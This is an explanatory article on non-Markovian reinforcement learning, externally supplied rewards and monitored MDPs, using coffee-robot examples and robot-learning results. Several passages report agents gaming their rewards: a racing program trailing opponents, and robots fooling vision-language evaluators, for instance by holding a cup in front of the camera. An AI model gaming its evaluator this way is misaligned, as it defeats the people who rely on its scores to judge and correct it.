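# Non-Markovian reinforcement learning and the assumption of externally supplied rewards

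## The standard model of states, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, the environment, and after each action receives a number, the reward, that rates how well things went. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Much of the theory rests on a mathematical model called the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The usual setting also assumes that something outside the agent computes and supplies the reward after every action. Non-Markovian reinforcement learning studies problems in which the reward or the next state also depends on earlier states and actions. Related research studies what an agent can do when nothing outside it supplies a reward.

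### The interaction loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low, and its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery and runs out of charge, someone has to rescue it, and the reward is −3.

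A single function describes everything the environment does. It gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$, given the current state and action:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. How the can-collecting robot came to have a low battery, for example, makes no difference to what happens next. A state has the Markov property if it includes everything about the past that still matters for the future. Sutton and Barto describe this property as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state".

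A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that earns the most reward in the long run, and the return makes "in the long run" precise:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 8.1 now. Some tasks, such as a game or a trip through a maze, divide into separate attempts, called episodes, and the sum stops at the end of the episode.

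The value of a state, $v_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows policy $\pi$. Since the return equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, the value can be written in two lines:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s\right]$$

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\left[r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\right]$$

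The second line is the Bellman equation. Deriving it from the first line uses the Markov property twice. The property ensures that the next reward has the same distribution however the agent reached $s$, and it allows the single number $v_\pi(s')$ to replace the expected return from $s'$ onward. If the reward also depends on something that happened ten steps ago, two visits to the same state can have different expected rewards and different futures, so one number per state no longer describes either visit.

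The version of this equation for the best possible policy takes the maximum over actions instead of averaging over them. For an environment with $n$ states, it is a system of $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, and an agent that has the solution can act optimally by looking one step ahead. An agent that had to keep a separate value for every possible past would have far more values to learn. Five states allow about 95 trillion different sequences of length twenty, and the agent would never encounter most of them.

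### Rewards that look back

The history at a step is the full sequence of observations and actions so far, and the history of a complete episode is a trajectory. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the latest state, action and next state, and non-Markovian if it depends on earlier parts of the history that the current state does not record. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove objected that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because people often want to reward a way of behaving and not just a situation.

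*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) keeps every part of the MDP except the reward function, which now takes the whole sequence of states as its input. The paper's smallest example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and gives a reward only the first time the agent reaches $s_1$. The last step of $s_0, s_1$ is therefore rewarded, while the last step of $s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1$ is not, even though both steps go from $s_0$ to $s_1$.

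This reference's running example comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020). A robot earns a reward for bringing coffee, but only if someone asked for it earlier and the robot has not served it yet. If the state records only the current situation, the reward is non-Markovian. Gaon and Brafman point out that a robot treating the reward as Markovian may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much a cup costs to make.

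Suppose, for example, that the robot's state is just the room it is in. Each time it enters the kitchen, it can make and deliver a cup or skip it. Skipping gives a reward of 0. A delivery always incurs a penalty of 4 and earns 10 if there is an open order, so the net reward is +6 with an open order and −4 without one. For simplicity, an order that the robot ignores lapses before its next visit.

| Visits with an open order | Average result of making a cup | What the room-only learner settles on | Its average per visit | Average per visit for a robot that remembers orders |
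|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 | never make coffee | 0 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |
| 6 in 10 | 0.6 × 10 − 4 = +2 | always make coffee | 2 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 |

The learner's estimates are correct as averages. Making a cup of coffee in that kitchen does lose 1 on average in the first row. But this average combines two situations that call for opposite actions, because the learner has only one entry, "kitchen", for both.

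Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, shows the blending step by step. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state and nudges it after every attempt:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The estimate for making coffee starts at 0 and is updated from the immediate reward alone, with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1. The first cup meets an open order and raises the estimate to 0.6. The next two do not, and they lower it to 0.14 and then to about −0.27. After that, the estimate drifts towards −1 and stays near it. More experience makes the average more accurate but does not improve the policy.

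*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves a general version of this. The agent acts on an agent state, a summary of the history that it updates at each step and that need not have the Markov property. If the process settles into stable long-run frequencies, Q-learning still converges, but to the solution of a Bellman equation with an averaged reward in place of the true one. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the task. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) notes that an early proof of this kind, for agents that treat raw observations as states, left open what the limit meant.

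If ignored orders stay open, the average reward the robot is trying to learn depends on its own behaviour. Suppose a new order arrives between visits with probability 0.3 whenever none is pending. A robot that always makes coffee finds an open order on 3 visits in 10 and loses 1 per cup on average, so it has reason to stop. Once it stops, orders stay open and almost any cup it tries would net 6, so it has reason to start again. A robot that makes coffee on a random fifth of its visits does better than one that always or never makes it, averaging about 0.56 per visit. An MDP always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but for a robot without memory, this problem does not. All of these policies fall well short of the 1.8 per visit that a robot with memory would earn.

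Gaon and Brafman observed the same failure in experiments. In one, the agent repeatedly chose among several levers and received a reward only after pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. The task has only one state, so standard algorithms settle on a single lever, and they earned nothing. When given the necessary memory of past pulls in advance, the same algorithms found the best policy within 100,000 steps.

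History dependence does not always hurt learning. On some tasks in a small grid world, where a robot cleaned stains and picked fruit, a plain learner beat more elaborate methods. A good route through the grid never required two different actions in the same state, so the learner did not need to track history. Preliminary tests suggested that this becomes much less likely as the environment grows.

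A non-Markovian reward can be made Markovian by adding the missing information to the state. For the coffee robot, that is one bit, "there is an open order", which a small automaton can keep up to date. Gaon and Brafman say that, pathological cases aside, some such addition always exists. In that sense, "non-Markovian" describes a reward together with a choice of state, and a designer with enough foresight could choose a state that makes the reward Markovian. A learning agent lacks that foresight because it starts with a fixed set of state variables and doesn't know the reward rule. Using the entire history as the state gives the Markov property by construction, but it doesn't help much because the same state never comes up twice, so the agent has no repeated visits to average over.

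### Three questions about a reward

The standard model makes assumptions about what the reward depends on, what computes it, and when the agent sees it. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold, but they are easy to confuse because the textbook diagram represents all three with a single arrow from environment to agent.

The coffee robot example violates only the assumption that rewards are Markovian. The robot's owner acts as the external evaluator (whatever computes the reward outside the agent, such as a person, a program or a set of sensors). The owner is always at home, judges every delivery and announces the result at once, but the reward depends on earlier events as well as the current state and action.

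*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only the timing of rewards fails. A human supervisor gives the rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer receives rewards, but its task is the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The reward rule can still be Markovian. The paper models such cases with monitored MDPs, which add a second process that determines whether the agent sees each reward. Timing can also fail in a milder way, when an evaluator scores a whole trajectory once at its end.

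*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that does chores and receives feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. Parisi and colleagues write that, ideally, the robot would eventually learn to judge its own actions without either. At that stage, it might spill water and immediately mark the spill as bad. This judgement would need only the current step and would arrive at every step, but it would come from the agent. That departs from the textbook convention, which treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

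The same situation can involve an unobserved reward or a non-Markovian one, depending on how the designer describes it. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, Parisi and colleagues would say that the bad reward occurred when the water spilled and the robot did not observe it. One could instead say that the reward occurred later, when the owner came home to a wet floor. The robot then observes every reward, but this reward depends on something it did hours ago, so either the reward is non-Markovian or the state must include a record of the spill. The first description seems better for learning because it assigns the bad reward to the action that caused it.

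### Hidden states and hidden rewards

Everything above may seem to fit the partially observable MDP (POMDP), which was already a well-developed model for agents that lack information. In a POMDP, the environment has a true state that obeys the Markov property, but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. The agent usually keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state, and revises it after every observation.

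If the coffee robot hears orders through a closed door, a muffled voice might leave it 70% sure that there is an open order. Making a cup is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3 on average, but the state is hidden, so even perfect memory won't remove the risk of a wasted cup. In the original example, the robot hears every order clearly and only has to remember it. One can formally treat "there is an open order" as a hidden variable there too, and Gaon and Brafman accept that some work on partial observability addresses their problem indirectly. But the robot's own history determines this variable, so the robot can track it exactly, without probabilities, once it knows the rule.

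A reward can be hidden even when the agent knows the state. Suppose the robot now hears the order, remembers it, and delivers the cup to an empty desk. It knows the state of the world but observes no reward. The POMDP does not cover this case because, as Kazemipour and colleagues observe, it limits what the agent can see of the state but still assumes that the agent sees every reward. A missing reward is also different from a reward of zero. A learner that recorded it as zero would count the delivery as a loss of 4, and could learn to stop serving whenever the owner is out. For the same reason, *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes hidden rewards from sparse ones. In chess, with +1 for a win and 0 for every move before the end, informative rewards are rare, but the agent sees every reward, including the zeros.

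In all of these cases the environment's underlying dynamics are Markovian, but that assumption can also be dropped. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes models in which only the reward depends on history from those, such as regular decision processes, in which the transitions do too. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the most general case, in which both the next observation and the reward can depend on the entire history. A coffee robot in that setting would need memory to predict the effects of its actions as well as their rewards.

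## Why rewards are assumed to come from outside, and why that fails in real settings

Most reinforcement learning research assumes a dependable evaluator. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the usual assumption that a meaningful reward is available to the agent at every moment, in any environment it might enter. Usually, a person has written a program that computes these rewards from states and actions. There are good reasons why an agent needs frequent rewards, and different ones why it should have no control over them.

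### What an external reward makes possible

The simplest reason for assuming that rewards come from outside is that the algorithms need them as input. Dynamic programming, the family of methods that solves the Bellman equation for an environment whose behaviour is already known, needs the expected reward for every state and action in advance. Q-learning needs only one observed reward $r$ after each action, but it can't perform the update without it. The calculations are the same, however, whether a robot works out the reward itself or receives it from its owner.

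Games and simulators can supply the reward with almost no extra work. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the environment's code computes the reward, and the total grows as long as the pole stays up. For AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. DeepMind's team ran a million training games in a day, and nobody had to judge any of them. A simulator already holds the full state of the game, so it can check any condition the designer can code.

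Somebody still has to choose the conditions, and Mathewson collects cases in which this took work. Go's rule sets give different winners in rare positions, so DeepMind had to pick one that gives every game a computable score. For OpenAI's Dota 2 program, expert players designed a weighted mix of signals from the video game. A version with rewards only for winning and losing learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's researchers, who trained a program to race in Gran Turismo, found that a reward for progress around the track was not enough. The program learned to follow a fast opponent and collect the reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. The simulator computes such rewards automatically, but only after people have designed them and revised them in response to what the agents did.

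Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent for a different reason. Their general rule is that anything the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore count as environment even though they are physically part of the robot, and so does the reward computation, which "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". If the coffee robot could give itself a reward of 10 for standing still, it would have no reason to learn to make coffee.

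This boundary limits only the agent's control. The robot may know exactly how its reward is calculated, and the reward is still external in Sutton and Barto's sense as long as the learning algorithm can't change the formula. Mathewson describes research that treats animals and some artificial agents as evaluating their situations internally, by a rule that evolution has fixed and that they can't directly modify within their lifetimes. The textbook rule therefore requires a formula that the agent can't change, but not a separate evaluator. It doesn't specify who supplies the formula or what information goes into it.

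An external reward also separates the task from the learner. If two programs play the same game under the same scoring, anyone can rank them. Mathewson grants that researchers can compare agents against one external standard, and that they lose this comparison once the reward is part of each agent. For example, a coffee robot that gives itself 10 for every cup will report higher scores than one that gives itself 10 only for wanted cups, although it serves people less well. The separation also keeps the designer's goal apart from ideas about how to reach it. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

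### Rewards as signals and rewards as functions

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, drop the reward signal from the textbook diagram. In their model, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation, and nothing else passes between them. The agent's reward is then a function of the history so far, $H_t$, together with the newest action and observation:

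$$R_{t+1} = r(H_t, A_t, O_{t+1})$$

One of their examples is an agent that plays a video game using only pictures of the screen. Its reward $r$ can be the difference between the score in the newest picture and the score in the one before.

The reward function $r$ covers the external signal as a special case, because if the robot observes the owner's announced score, $r can return that score. Treating the reward as a function also makes it easy to set many tasks in one environment, because a new task changes only $r$. Since $r$ takes the whole history as input, it doesn't have to be Markovian. For the coffee robot, it can return +6 for delivering a cup if the history contains an order with no delivery since, and −4 if it doesn't.

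The drawback is that $r$ can use only what the agent has done and observed. If the robot leaves a drink on a desk and cannot find out whether anyone drank it, no choice of $r$ can make the reward depend on that. The robot's owner could reward it on that basis, because she knows whether she drank it.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) name these two situations in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. They point out that "receives" has two readings. If the agent observes the reward, or can compute it from its observations, they call the goal subjective. If an external observer supplies the number as an extra input, they call the goal objective. A subjective goal ranks the agent's own possible histories, while an objective goal ranks the histories that a designer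 might experience, which can include events that the agent never observes. The terms indicate whose observations the goal is about, not whose judgement is better.

For an objective goal, Bowling and colleagues have the designer discount each reward before sending it, which preserves the usual interface of one number per step. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery worth 6 on the fourth step would reach the robot as 6 × 0.9³, or about 4.4. The designer must therefore track the accumulated discount as well as the events.

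Some rewards ask more of an evaluator's memory. Suppose that a function $u$ assigns a value to every complete history. An obvious reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ is the increase in value that the step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history with the new step added. The rewards along a history add up to its total value, apart from a constant, so an agent that maximises them pursues exactly the intended goal. But computing them can require complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to do this, and so may a bounded external observer, which is why they ask which goals need only a Markovian reward. Having an outsider compute the rewards does not reduce the memory required. For example, an owner who has forgotten whether she ordered coffee can judge a delivered cup no better than a robot that has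 also forgotten.

### Evaluators outside the simulator

A simulator's evaluator can access every variable, respond immediately and store whatever its programmer wants. For a physical robot, people have to build or provide each of these capabilities.

Until about 2020, most successful experiments in robot learning relied on special equipment around the robot, as Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. One group tracked positions with a motion-capture system, another attached a sensor to a door so that a program could compute the reward for opening it, and a third used an extra robot to pick up the balls that the first robot dropped. Such equipment gives one laboratory task the conveniences of a simulator, but the next task needs different equipment, and a robot that works in people's homes can't count on having any.

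People can replace the sensors, but they are slow. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write that rewards for real robots typically require either laborious human labelling or brittle handcrafted objectives. The robot arms in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) execute 50 commands a second on tasks that last 5 to 15 minutes, so even a 5-minute attempt contains about 15,000 commands, too many for anyone to rate one by one.

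Evaluators also miss things. An owner who watches the cup arrive at her desk doesn't see the coffee on the kitchen floor, so she rewards a messy delivery as highly as a clean one. If rushing causes spills but gets the cup there sooner, the robot will learn to rush. Automatic evaluators have similar trouble. Some are vision-language models, neural networks that process images and text together. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues) reports that even the strongest of these models, when used to score robots, often fail if part of the scene is out of view or conditions differ from those in training. Robots can then earn reward by exploiting the model's perceptual errors without solving the task.

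A reward is due one step after the action, but sometimes the result doesn't exist yet. Suppose the robot serves coffee at five in the afternoon and its owner then lies awake at midnight. If she scored the cup on delivery, she scored it too high. If she waits until morning, the score arrives after the robot has taken hundreds of other actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) criticise scoring actions before their results are known, which they call human prejudgement. For example, an expert might rate health advice without learning how it affected anyone's health. They argue that this limits performance because the agent can't discover strategies better than those the rater appreciates.

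An MDP allows a reward to come long after the action that earned it, provided that the state still records whatever the reward depends on. Chess meets this condition because the final position shows who has won. But if a reward given at midnight depends on who served coffee at five, the state of the bedroom at midnight doesn't include that information, so the reward is non-Markovian unless the agent or the evaluator keeps a record.

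### A robot hand that computed its own rewards

Zhu and colleagues set three requirements for robots that learn in the real world without special equipment. The robot must learn from its own raw sensor readings (such as camera images), obtain its rewards from those same readings, and keep learning without anyone putting the objects back after each attempt. They developed a system, R3L, to try to meet all three requirements at once.

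In less than an hour, a person takes 200 photographs of the finished task, such as an abacus with its beads in the right places. A neural network then learns to distinguish these photographs from images the robot records during its own attempts, and it keeps learning as the robot keeps trying. The network's output is high when the current image resembles the photographs. The robot uses this output as its reward, so no one has to write a program that locates the beads.

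To do without resets, the system alternates between a policy that tries to complete the task and one that is rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations. The second policy tends to scramble the objects, which gives the first a new starting point. Zhu and colleagues added the second policy after a simpler design failed in simulation. A simulated hand that had moved an object close to its target tended to stay there, so its rewards during training looked good. When the researchers started it from other positions, it performed badly because it had hardly practised from them.

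Learned rewards made training slower. In one simulated task, a standard algorithm that knew the object's exact position and got a reset after each attempt needed about 200,000 samples with the true reward and about 700,000 with the learned one. Without resets, it needed 500,000 and 1 million. When it had to work from images without resets, it failed with both kinds of reward. The full system, which also compressed each image into a short list of numbers before learning from it, could solve the simulated tasks under these conditions.

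On a real three-fingered robotic hand with a single camera, a version without the image compression learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of its target and to slide beads to within 2 centimetres of theirs. It did well after 5 hours of training on one task and 17 hours on the other. After about 20 hours of training, a bead-moving policy succeeded in more than 80% of ten test runs, while random movements succeeded in 10%. The simpler design, without the scrambling policy, failed from most starting positions.

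During training, the robot computed every reward itself, but people had defined the goal through the photographs and still had to check whether the robot had reached it. Because the objects had no sensors, the researchers couldn't measure success while the robot was learning, so they tested saved policies afterwards and set up the beads by hand for each run. The tasks suited this method because a single picture shows whether the beads are in place. A picture of a full cup on a desk doesn't show whether anyone asked for it, so a classifier that works from single images could not score the coffee robot correctly, however many photographs it learned from.

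### Robot learning in 2026

Six years later, robots can learn much longer and messier tasks, but the leading systems still depend on human judges. Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, trained a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. After each attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure. This label is an outcome reward, a single score for a whole trajectory. A fixed formula then turns it into a per-step reward, one number for every step up to the last step $T$:

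$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large, so any failure scores badly. A success at step 300 gets a total of −300 and one at step 400 gets −400, which encourages the robot to work faster. Nothing in the formula is specific to shirts or coffee, so the same formula is used for every task. Amin and colleagues train a second network to predict the remaining total from any point in an attempt, and use its predictions to mark which movements did better than expected.

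The resulting robots made espresso continuously for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. On espresso and the most varied laundry, learning from the robots' own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, the researchers set out shirts in a position that had often led an earlier version to fold them wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

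These robots meet Zhu and colleagues' requirement to learn from raw images, but not the other two. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on people to label rewards, intervene when the robot goes wrong, and reset the scene. The system does reduce the work of setting up a new task, because someone who can tell a well-folded shirt from a badly folded one can label the rewards, and nobody has to write a new reward program. But that person's work still grows with the number of attempts, and one round of training on T-shirts used 300 attempts.

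Other researchers are trying to automate the labelling. Lee and colleagues assembled a dataset called RoboReward from large collections of real robot recordings and trained two vision-language models on it to act as evaluators. One of those collections consists mostly of successes, so it provides few examples of the failures the models have to recognise. According to *Better Reward Models for Robots*, handcrafted reward functions are laborious to make but often work better than general-purpose vision-language models, and the RoboReward models narrowed the gap.

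The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, warn that false positives, where the evaluator approves a failed attempt, can severely harm learning. Occasional random mistakes would mostly average out. But if a cup held in front of the camera reliably looks as if it were on the desk, the robot will sooner or later discover this and then hold the cup there every time, since that earns full reward for less effort. The evaluator's average accuracy on ordinary recordings is a poor guide to this risk, because the robots in those recordings were not trying to maximize its reward.

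Schroeder and colleagues responded by training a model specifically to track a robot's progress in video, and used its output as the only reward. Robots learned new tasks this way, and the model generalised better than the other vision-language models in their comparison. An evaluator that works from video can also, in principle, take account of earlier events in the attempt, so it could detect the order for coffee as well as the cup if the recording included both.

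### The cost of a reward for every task

In his paper, Mathewson distinguishes the problem most researchers work on, how to maximise a given reward efficiently, from the question of where the reward comes from, who designs it and how. It was reasonable to expect a reward at every moment in games, because people had programmed the games, but, as Mathewson puts it, "we do not program the world". If people must define a reward function before an agent can start on any new task, the range of things agents can learn grows only as fast as people can write the functions.

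Mathewson argues that nobody can know whether an algorithm works for any reward if it has been tested only on rewards that the experimenters wrote. Those rewards may be unlike anything an agent would meet elsewhere. This is his answer to the objection that researchers needn't care where a reward comes from, because they study algorithms that should work for any reward. Another objection is that nobody asks where the labels come from in supervised learning, in which programs learn from labelled examples. Mathewson thinks people do ask, and that researchers examine and document their datasets more carefully than their rewards.

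He still expects rewards to come from people, but wants better ways to collect their opinions, such as asking them to rank trajectories or describe the states they want an agent to reach. Models trained on the answers could then supply the rewards. He objects to the hand-written reward function and would accept another kind of external evaluator.

The argument is persuasive about hand-written rewards, but it includes no experiments, and recent work has weakened one of its premises, that a new task needs a new reward function. A single formula now covers laundry, boxes and espresso, and the effort has moved to judging the results. Whether that effort can keep up with the number of tasks depends mainly on how well learned evaluators perform on tasks they weren't prepared for, and the robot results from 2026 are mixed on this point.

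### Measured rewards and automatic checkers

Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about rewards from outside the agent. They argue that agents able to act and observe widely in the world will find plenty of signals to learn from, such as heart rate, exam results, energy use, profit, error rates and the strength of a material. They call rewards based on such signals grounded because the signals measure the results of an action. A person's report can also be grounded, such as one from someone who has eaten a cake, while an expert's opinion of the recipe is prejudgement.

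No single measurement captures what most users want, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that users can steer. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and put out one number. If a user asked to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user asked for help with Spanish, it might be an exam result. The user would also say from time to time how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the network accordingly. One way to write this is as two nested problems, where $\phi$ stands for the network's settings and $F$ for the user's satisfaction with a policy:

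$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_\phi(H_t)\right], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_\phi F(\pi_\phi)$$

The agent solves the problem on the left using a large number of measurements. The problem on the right needs the user's opinion, but much less often. They write that a small amount of human data could therefore support a large amount of learning without human involvement.

Silver and Sutton only sketch this approach and report no experiment that tests it. It would remove the need for a person to score each action, and it would suit history-dependent goals because the network can take in a long record of events. It would help less with delayed results. If a student sits one exam a term, the agent gets three results a year. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes time, citing drug trials as an example. They also see this slowness as a possible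 safeguard, since it may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

A measurement can also fail to show whether the goal was met. With a scale under the coffee cup, the robot could detect that the cup had been emptied without anyone reporting it, but the reading would be the same if the owner had poured the coffee into a plant. Silver and Sutton propose user feedback, which could gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. The correction also depends on users noticing the problem, which is limited by what they can see and remember.

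The case for an external evaluator is strongest where a program can check the result. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The proving system checks every step of a proof by fixed rules, and the entire proof is available to it. Checking an attempt takes no human time, and later events can't change whether a proof is correct. Programming is similar because an agent can run its code and observe what happens.

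In domains where a program can check the result, such as theorem proving and programming, most of the difficulties that robots face disappear, and the textbook assumption that rewards come from outside is close to true. The checker may still return a result only at the end, and people still have to state the right theorem or write adequate tests. Many other tasks are only partly checkable. A clock can time a robot folding a shirt, but Amin and colleagues still need a person to judge the fold. In a home, that person may be out for much of the day, as is the owner of the household robot that Parisi and colleagues describe.

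## Learning when the reward is only sometimes visible

Parisi and colleagues designed the monitored MDP (Mon-MDP) for agents such as a household robot that must keep washing the dishes while its owner is out. The monitor, the second process in this model, determines whether the agent sees each reward but not what the reward is, unlike the reward monitors that compute rewards from a record of events.

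### The environment and the monitor

The environment and the monitor each have their own states, actions and rewards, marked $e$ and $m$. For the household robot, the environment state $s^e$ could include the robot's position and the dirty dishes. The monitor state $s^m$ could include whether the owner is home and which sensors work. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The robot observes both states and chooses a joint action. This consists of an environment action $a^e$, such as washing a plate, and a monitor action $a^m$, such as asking the owner to watch.
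2. The environment generates a reward $r^e$ that depends only on $s^e$ and $a^e$. For spilling water, it might be −5.
3. The monitor turns $r^e$ into a proxy reward $\hat r^e$, which is what the robot observes. The proxy is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "not observed".
4. The robot also receives a monitor reward $r^m$, which it always observes. This might be −0.2 for interrupting the owner.
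5. Both states change. The next environment state depends only on $s^e$ and $a^e$, but the next monitor state depends on both states and both actions, because the robot may, for example, have moved out of a sensor's range.

In symbols, the robot sees the proxy on the left but has to maximise the sum on the right:

$$\hat r^e_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t), \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right)\right]$$

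Since the sum contains the true reward, a spill subtracts 5 from it even if the robot sees only $\bot$. The robot therefore gains nothing by breaking a sensor or spilling water where nobody will look. Keeping the two processes apart is also useful in practice, because a robot that knows when its owner is usually home can save unfamiliar actions for those hours. It can reuse that knowledge when it gets new chores in the same house.

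### Treating a missing reward as zero

Parisi and colleagues use an example with three states, A, B and C, to show what can go wrong. A round trip between A and B includes a move worth −10 and one worth +2. A round trip between B and C includes a move worth −1 and one worth +1. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy is to go back and forth between B and C. Before each move, the agent can ask for monitoring without penalty. If it doesn't ask, it sees $\bot$ instead of the reward.

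| Round trip | True total | Apparent total if the agent counts $\bot$ as 0 | Apparent total if the monitor clips rewards to between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −8 | +2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | +1 | 0 |

An agent that counts $\bot$ as 0 learns to ask for monitoring on the +2 move but not on the −10 move. The trip between A and B then seems to earn 2, so the agent chooses it and loses 8 each time. The last column shows the effect of a monitor that clips rewards to a fixed range, as many researchers do during training. The two trips then look equally good even to an agent that always asks for monitoring.

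The agent could instead skip the update whenever it sees $\bot$. Its estimate for making the −10 move without monitoring would then stay at its initial value. If that value is too high, the agent can keep making the move indefinitely. To avoid this, the agent has to apply what it learned about a move while monitored to the same move when unmonitored.

### Why not call it delayed feedback?

If the penalty for a spill arrives only when the owner comes home, the reward is non-Markovian unless the state includes a record of past spills. Even recording only whether the robot has spilled water in each of 20 places would multiply the number of states by $2^{20}$, about a million.

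Parisi and colleagues also object that the delayed version changes the task. If the water dries before the owner returns, no penalty arrives, so a robot that spills only in the morning has done nothing wrong by that standard. In a Mon-MDP, the spill is bad when it happens, even if the water later dries.

### What the agent can and cannot learn

Every Mon-MDP has an optimal policy, but the agent may have no way to find it. Parisi and colleagues prove that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite, three conditions are sufficient for an algorithm to find it. The agent must be able to get from any joint state to any other. It must be able to see the reward for every environment state and action in at least some circumstances. And the monitor must be truthful, meaning that the proxy is always either the true reward or $\bot$. The researchers suggest that some of these conditions could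 be relaxed.

Their proof uses Q-learning with a reward model. In the simplest case this is a table $\hat R(s^e, a^e)$ that stores the average of the rewards the agent has seen for each environment state and action. The agent updates the table only when it sees a reward, but it uses the table at every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\hat R(s^e,a^e) + r^m + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

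Here $s$ and $a$ are the joint state and action. With unlimited exploration, the averages approach the true mean rewards, and the update then behaves like ordinary Q-learning. Because the table ignores the monitor state, a penalty the robot once saw for spilling water still counts when the owner is out.

The guarantee fails if the agent can never see some reward that matters. A Mon-MDP is solvable if at least one policy is best under every reward function that the agent cannot rule out, however long it explores. Otherwise it is unsolvable. In the extreme case, the monitor always returns $\bot$, so any policy could be best. Researchers call this problem hopeless.

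For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues adopt a minimax rule that Parisi and colleagues had proposed. The agent assumes that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and follows the best policy for that worst case. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what it gets on the left, so it takes the gold even if the treasure is there. The rule protects the agent against the worst outcome, but can make it lose a lot of reward when most of the hidden rewards are good.

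### Five ways to handle a missing reward

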